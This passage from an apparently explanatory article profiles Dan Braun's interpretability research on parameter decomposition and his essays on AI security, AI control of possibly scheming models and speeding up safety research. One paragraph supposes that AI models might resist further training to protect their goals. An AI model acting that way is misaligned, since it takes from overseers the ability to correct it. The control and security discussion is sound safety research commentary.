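When they judged each set of subcomponents only by what it predicted with everything else removed, they found a set of just six. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost" through the model's fourth attention layer, the part of that layer's block that moves information between positions in the text. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six, the probability of "her" is 0.895, higher than in the complete model.

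This explanation omits most of the computation. When the optimiser chose the worst masks for the remaining subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents can produce "her", but they cannot suppress other parts of the model that make different words more likely.

The team then repeated the search with worst-case masks and found a set of 150 subcomponents. The probability with this set is 0.443 under these masks, so even the larger set is incomplete. The six still matter, since they correspond almost exactly to the strongest routes through the larger set, and removing one of them from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

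A matching sentence about a prince gave 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess set. The six-part explanation for the prince sentence was less specific to one gender. When the team ran the princess sentence using only those six parts, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun by default and predicts "her" only with extra information.

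Even for the larger sets, the diagram shows only how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular sentence. It doesn't give the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's prediction from the diagram alone.

### How much the decomposition captures

One way to judge the decomposition is to compare its predictions with those of the original model earlier in training. A score of 10% for compute recovered means the masked model predicts only as well as the original did after 10% of its training.

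| Subcomponents in use | Prediction loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with *g* above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with *g* above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The masked versions therefore recover between 8% and 27%. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with 10% for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although the two models' training may not have been equally compute-efficient. The result is respectable for a method that replaces parts of every layer, but the subcomponents VPD marks as needed still leave out much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training.

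The worst-case results are more troubling. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents wrecks the output. The team does not know how much robustness is enough, but suggests that a decomposition should at least withstand the ablations researchers are likely to perform.

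This matters to anyone hoping to build a full account of a model from explanations of single inputs. If one set of subcomponents explains one sentence and a second set explains another, the two sets together should still work for both. Only a decomposition that is robust enough guarantees this, and the team is unsure whether theirs is.

VPD's advantage over transcoders also depends on how the transcoders were trained. For a given number of active parts, VPD damaged predictions less than transcoders with standard training, but not less than those the team trained end to end. The best transcoders with 16 active entries per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. VPD's increase, however, stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 with or without earlier errors in its input, while the transcoders' increase was less stable.

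### Editing the model by hand

If subcomponents are real parts of the model's algorithm, changing one should have a predictable effect. The team tried to make the model finish every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Most colons have nothing to do with emoticons, so the team could not simply change how the model treats colons. But it found six subcomponents in one matrix that responded specifically to the first character of an emoticon, and changed the write direction of one of them to point strongly towards the letter "o".

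The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions. The team compared it with a LoRA, a small trained add-on to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised subcomponents. The comparison was still partly favourable to VPD, because the team used the emoticon subcomponent to find the LoRA's training examples. Editing by hand may be most useful when correctly labelled examples are hard to get, or when someone needs to know exactly what changed.

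### Are ordinary neurons good enough?

Parameter decomposition would be less necessary if a model's own neurons were good enough units for studying it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a paper in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, argues that neurons give a more compact description of a network than researchers had thought. If so, researchers could study much of a network without first training a decomposition, which takes a lot of compute. The VPD paper's main comparisons leave this objection open because they are with transcoders, not the model's own neurons.

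The strongest case for decomposition may be in attention layers, which researchers usually divide into units called heads. In the language model, one head attends mainly to the previous token, but other heads in the same layer also do this to some extent. Using VPD, the team traced the behaviour to one pair of subcomponents that spans several heads. When they removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been strong. Studying neurons, or one head at a time, would not have shown that these heads share a mechanism.

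## Public views on AI security, research speed and ambition

Braun has published three essays and a page of short posts under his own name on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He also co-signed several Apollo posts there, which give the organisation's positions, not necessarily his.

Braun posted the earliest essay, *Navigating public AI x-risk hype while pursuing technical solutions*, in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) In the post, which received no comments, he wrote that he expected the surge of public interest to last and worried that it would distract technical researchers. They might choose problems that frightened their friends or impressed someone famous, and lose working time to the news. He saw some value in following the debate, since a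 technical solution is of little use if no developer would adopt it. But he planned to read less AI news, stay off Twitter and spend more time on a more technical forum.

### Why safety methods need security

In October 2024, while at Apollo, Braun wrote about a problem that he thought other safety researchers were leaving to someone else. When he brought up the security of AI models, they often agreed that it mattered but said it didn't really affect their own work. He used AI control as a counterexample. Control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its developer, for example by having another AI check its outputs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

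1. Control is meant for models that deliberately work against their developers. Such models would probably be capable enough to do great harm without it.
2. The most capable state hackers would therefore try hard to steal these models, or the knowledge needed to build them.
3. A developer's control measures do not restrain a copy in someone else's hands.
4. AI companies are not on track to stop such thieves in the coming years.

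Braun concluded that control would help in those years only if at least one of five conditions held. Scheming models might be too weak to attract top hackers, or only developers with excellent security might build them. Research on control might become useful later, once security had improved. Controlling the developer's own copy might still reduce the total harm, though he thought this point much weaker for models that could threaten human survival. Finally, the thieves might control the model well and not misuse it.

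Much depends on the third premise, which one commenter disputed, arguing that control is still useful after a theft. Part of its purpose is to get good work out of a model that can't be trusted, and a developer could still do that with its own copy. If China had stolen a model, for instance, the two sides might agree to slow down and keep their copies from escaping. The developer could then use large amounts of AI labour to find a cheaper and more reliable way to align models. The commenter admitted that this would be a dismal position, and agreed that security might matter more than technical safety research done in advance.

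Another commenter thought the argument also counted against research on alignment, which tries to give models the right aims. They reasoned that even an aligned model would be dangerous once stolen, because the theft could lead to a war fought with AI or push the developer into building stronger models too quickly. But if theft undermines nearly every approach, it is mainly a reason to spend more on security, and the argument is less useful for choosing which research to do. Alignment still differs from other approaches because a thief who copies an aligned model's parameters gets the alignment too, at least until they retrain it.

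Braun accepted that control was not a special case. He changed the post's title to cover any method that takes real effort to operate after training, and gave monitoring with interpretability, his own field, as an example. He also conceded that he had probably underestimated how much control anyone would need to get useful work from a scheming model. Thieves would then have a reason to use control themselves, but he didn't want to rely on them doing so.

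A reader asked Braun why he didn't work on security himself. He replied that he was excited about the interpretability project his team had started (probably parameter decomposition) and hoped he was a good influence on it. He also hadn't worked out what he could most usefully do in security. His ideas included forecasting which models attackers would want and how long a laboratory would need to reach a given level of protection, building demonstrations for national security officials, and joining a laboratory to improve its security.

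### The price of stopping state hackers

In January 2025 Braun wrote a longer essay on how much AI companies still had to improve their security. He measured them against the five levels of protection against theft of a model's parameters described in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND. Level SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, SL4 routine operations by leading state agencies, and SL5 most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

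Braun thought the leading companies were at least several years from reaching even a reduced version of SL5. Some of the hardware that RAND recommended did not exist yet. Researchers also depended on a lot of outside software, and replacing it with in-house software would bring its own risks, because fewer people would be using it and finding its faults. Companies would also have to change their staff's habits, such as gossiping about confidential work.

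His estimate depends on SL5 being the right target, which is uncertain. Some of the experts RAND surveyed thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

Braun also argued that strict security would slow research a lot, perhaps safety research most of all. Much safety research consists of experimenting on the most capable model available, and a secure company cannot let many people do this. Researchers would wait for approvals, see fewer of their colleagues' results and have less help from the newest models. Interpretability might suffer especially, because exporting large amounts of experimental data could reveal too much about a model's parameters. He didn't estimate the size of the slowdown, but called it "a minimal price to pay" for companies whose technology might cause extreme harm.

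He also thought imperfect security was worth having. Shutting out weaker attackers would still limit how many groups had a model, because a state that stole it would probably try to keep it from terrorists. He warned that attackers might be able to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging a model without stealing it.

Braun later interpreted Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard as covering the firms that supply the company's computing power. He based this on the standard's requirement that Anthropic document how models in a partner's environment will meet the same criteria.

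### Who would end up with advanced AI

In the January essay, Braun also considered what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, arrived soon. Even if the first company to build it somehow made itself safe from theft and sabotage, he expected other groups in the West, and perhaps in China, to build their own within a year. Anyone hoping for a good outcome would then have to explain why the spread of AGI would be safe, or what would stop it.

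Braun put the chance of short timelines in which no single company holds a crucial secret at more than 20%. By short timelines he meant, very roughly, those in a published forecast he linked to. The forecast predicted, among other things, that AI companies would have between 10,000 and 1 million automated AI researchers in 2028. Braun gave up to a 70% chance of this happening before 2035, and he thought the extra years would not change the picture much.

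Braun thought that in these scenarios, barring a crippling world war, only strong intervention by the US government could keep several parties from getting AGI. The government would most likely start its own project or partner with one company, and stop everyone else under its power from advancing the frontier. Otherwise he expected AGI to spread from companies with poor security, probably ending in catastrophe. He therefore advised companies to build secure facilities early, so that the government would choose to work with them. If timelines were longer, he thought one company might gain a big enough lead to buy out its rivals.

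Nobody commented on this essay either. Its weakest part is the discussion of a government project. Braun explained why one might be necessary, but did not estimate how likely it was or show that it would be safe. He said he spent little time planning for a future without intervention, so the essay is of little use to anyone who thinks that future is likely.

Later in the first half of 2025, he suggested that progress might also slow if AI models resisted further training because it could change their goals. This would slow progress only if models could not become more capable without risking such changes, and only if it happened at every leading developer. Braun thought the chance might be low but not low enough to dismiss. One reader replied that a model with a sound argument for stopping could publish it, which might persuade other models.

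### How much AI could speed up safety research

Braun once thought that AI could plausibly speed up safety research two or three times, but that a tenfold speedup would require AI so capable that it might well take over. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, from June 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind. He still thought good ideas were the main bottleneck, but researchers put a great deal of effort into testing them, and moderately capable AI agents could do much of that work.

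His example was parameter decomposition, where most of his team's time had gone into a loop:

1. Test the current method on toy models, using many combinations of settings.
2. Study the measurements and plots to see what might be going wrong.
3. Try more settings, or change the training process.
4. Repeat.

The team couldn't avoid this by testing everything at once. It was considering more than 20 possible changes to the training process, and it wanted to know which settings worked best and how they affected one another. Testing every combination of five values for just four settings takes 625 runs, and someone then has to interpret the results.

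Braun wanted a large group of agents to run the loop instead, each only a few times, because he expected mid-2025 models to go off track after that. People would review a selection of the results and decide what to explore next. He expected the largest gain from having agents rerun experiments with new settings. Designing good changes to the method was too hard for them, but their suggestions might still give a researcher an idea.

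He estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to tools, without better models, could make this research three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. He thought a tenfold speedup would need somewhat more capable models, which could run more of the research loop alone and offer better ideas. He didn't expect these models to pose a large existential risk unless people used them almost everywhere with minimal controls. He also didn't favour pushing AI forward until it was extremely useful for safety and then stopping, because momentum makes it harder to stop.

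If AI agents take over a share *s* of the work and finish it instantly, research becomes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A threefold speedup therefore requires handing over two-thirds of the work, a fivefold speedup 80% and a tenfold speedup 90%. If coming up with ideas takes a fifth of the team's time, the speedup can't exceed fivefold unless AI helps with the ideas too.

Two months later Braun cut his estimate of the speedup on his current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. His team had moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken under an hour now took more than three, the measurements were harder to interpret, and the team had to choose what to try more carefully. He stood by the original figure for the earlier work but said he had generalised too far from it. He still believed he had once underestimated the possible speedup, but by less than he had thought in June.

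One commenter agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial tasks but doubted that these were easy to automate. They had already made their own experiments quick to run, and expected better infrastructure to help more than agents would.

### Ambitious research and who pays for it

In May 2026, soon after his team published its language model paper, Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the median AI safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems. He thought jobs and funding favoured less risky choices. He thanked people who had taken risks on ambitious research that failed, even when others could see at the time that it probably would, as long as it was unlikely to do active harm. He had planned to list examples but felt uncomfortable choosing them without a more careful analysis.

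One commenter objected that ambition had made Braun's own field, mechanistic interpretability, worse. The commenter thought the field had probably been bad for AI safety overall because it took people away from other work, and that its researchers should have been more practical or more careful in claiming progress. Braun replied that he had grouped together people who give up money and recognition for research they think valuable, whether ambitious or not, and people who try to solve fundamental problems that could greatly improve our ability to control AI. He recognised that the case for the second group depends on how much ambitious work is worth, and guessed that he valued it more than the commenter did. His examples of ambitious work included deep learning theory and some interpretability, but he considered applying sparse autoencoders to a new problem incremental.

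Other commenters defended narrow research because it gives quick feedback. They also argued that the median safety researcher is probably new to the field, and perhaps to research, so advising more ambition might be a mistake. Braun agreed that narrow work has high value and encouraged new researchers to do it, but he wanted people to know why they were doing it. His team had seen the trade-off the year before, when moving to real models made its experiments slower and harder to judge.

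The funding claim drew the most specific evidence. A commenter from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the funder expected to move about $1 billion from its main partner into AI grants in 2026. The $40 million is about 4% of that, but the periods differ and the commenter counted only one kind of ambitious work. Such research does receive substantial funding, but these figures don't show whether researchers still have a stronger incentive to do something else.

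Braun clarified that his point was about what people give up to do ambitious research. He guessed that Steven Byrnes, who has funding to study the safety of brain-like AI, could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company. Braun had not meant that ambitious researchers cannot get funding, or that grantmakers could easily fix the problem. Ambitious proposals are hard to judge in any field, because they often lack short-term milestones and the applicants may have no obvious track record.

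Later in 2026 Braun proposed a "speak-your-mind day" on 30 November, on which staff at the leading AI companies would publicly say when they expected superintelligence and what might follow. He thought most of them stayed quiet because they feared their employers, didn't want to stand out or rarely posted anything, and that speaking out together would be safer. Commenters doubted that staff could say much without hinting at confidential information, and some suggested anonymous statements, which Braun feared would have less impact. One lab employee replied that they and quite a few others were already happy to say what they believed.

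Senior staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, signed an open letter in 2026 about being able to control the pace of frontier AI, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But Anthropic endorsed the letter, so its employees' signatures are weak evidence of whether they feel free to disagree with the company in public.
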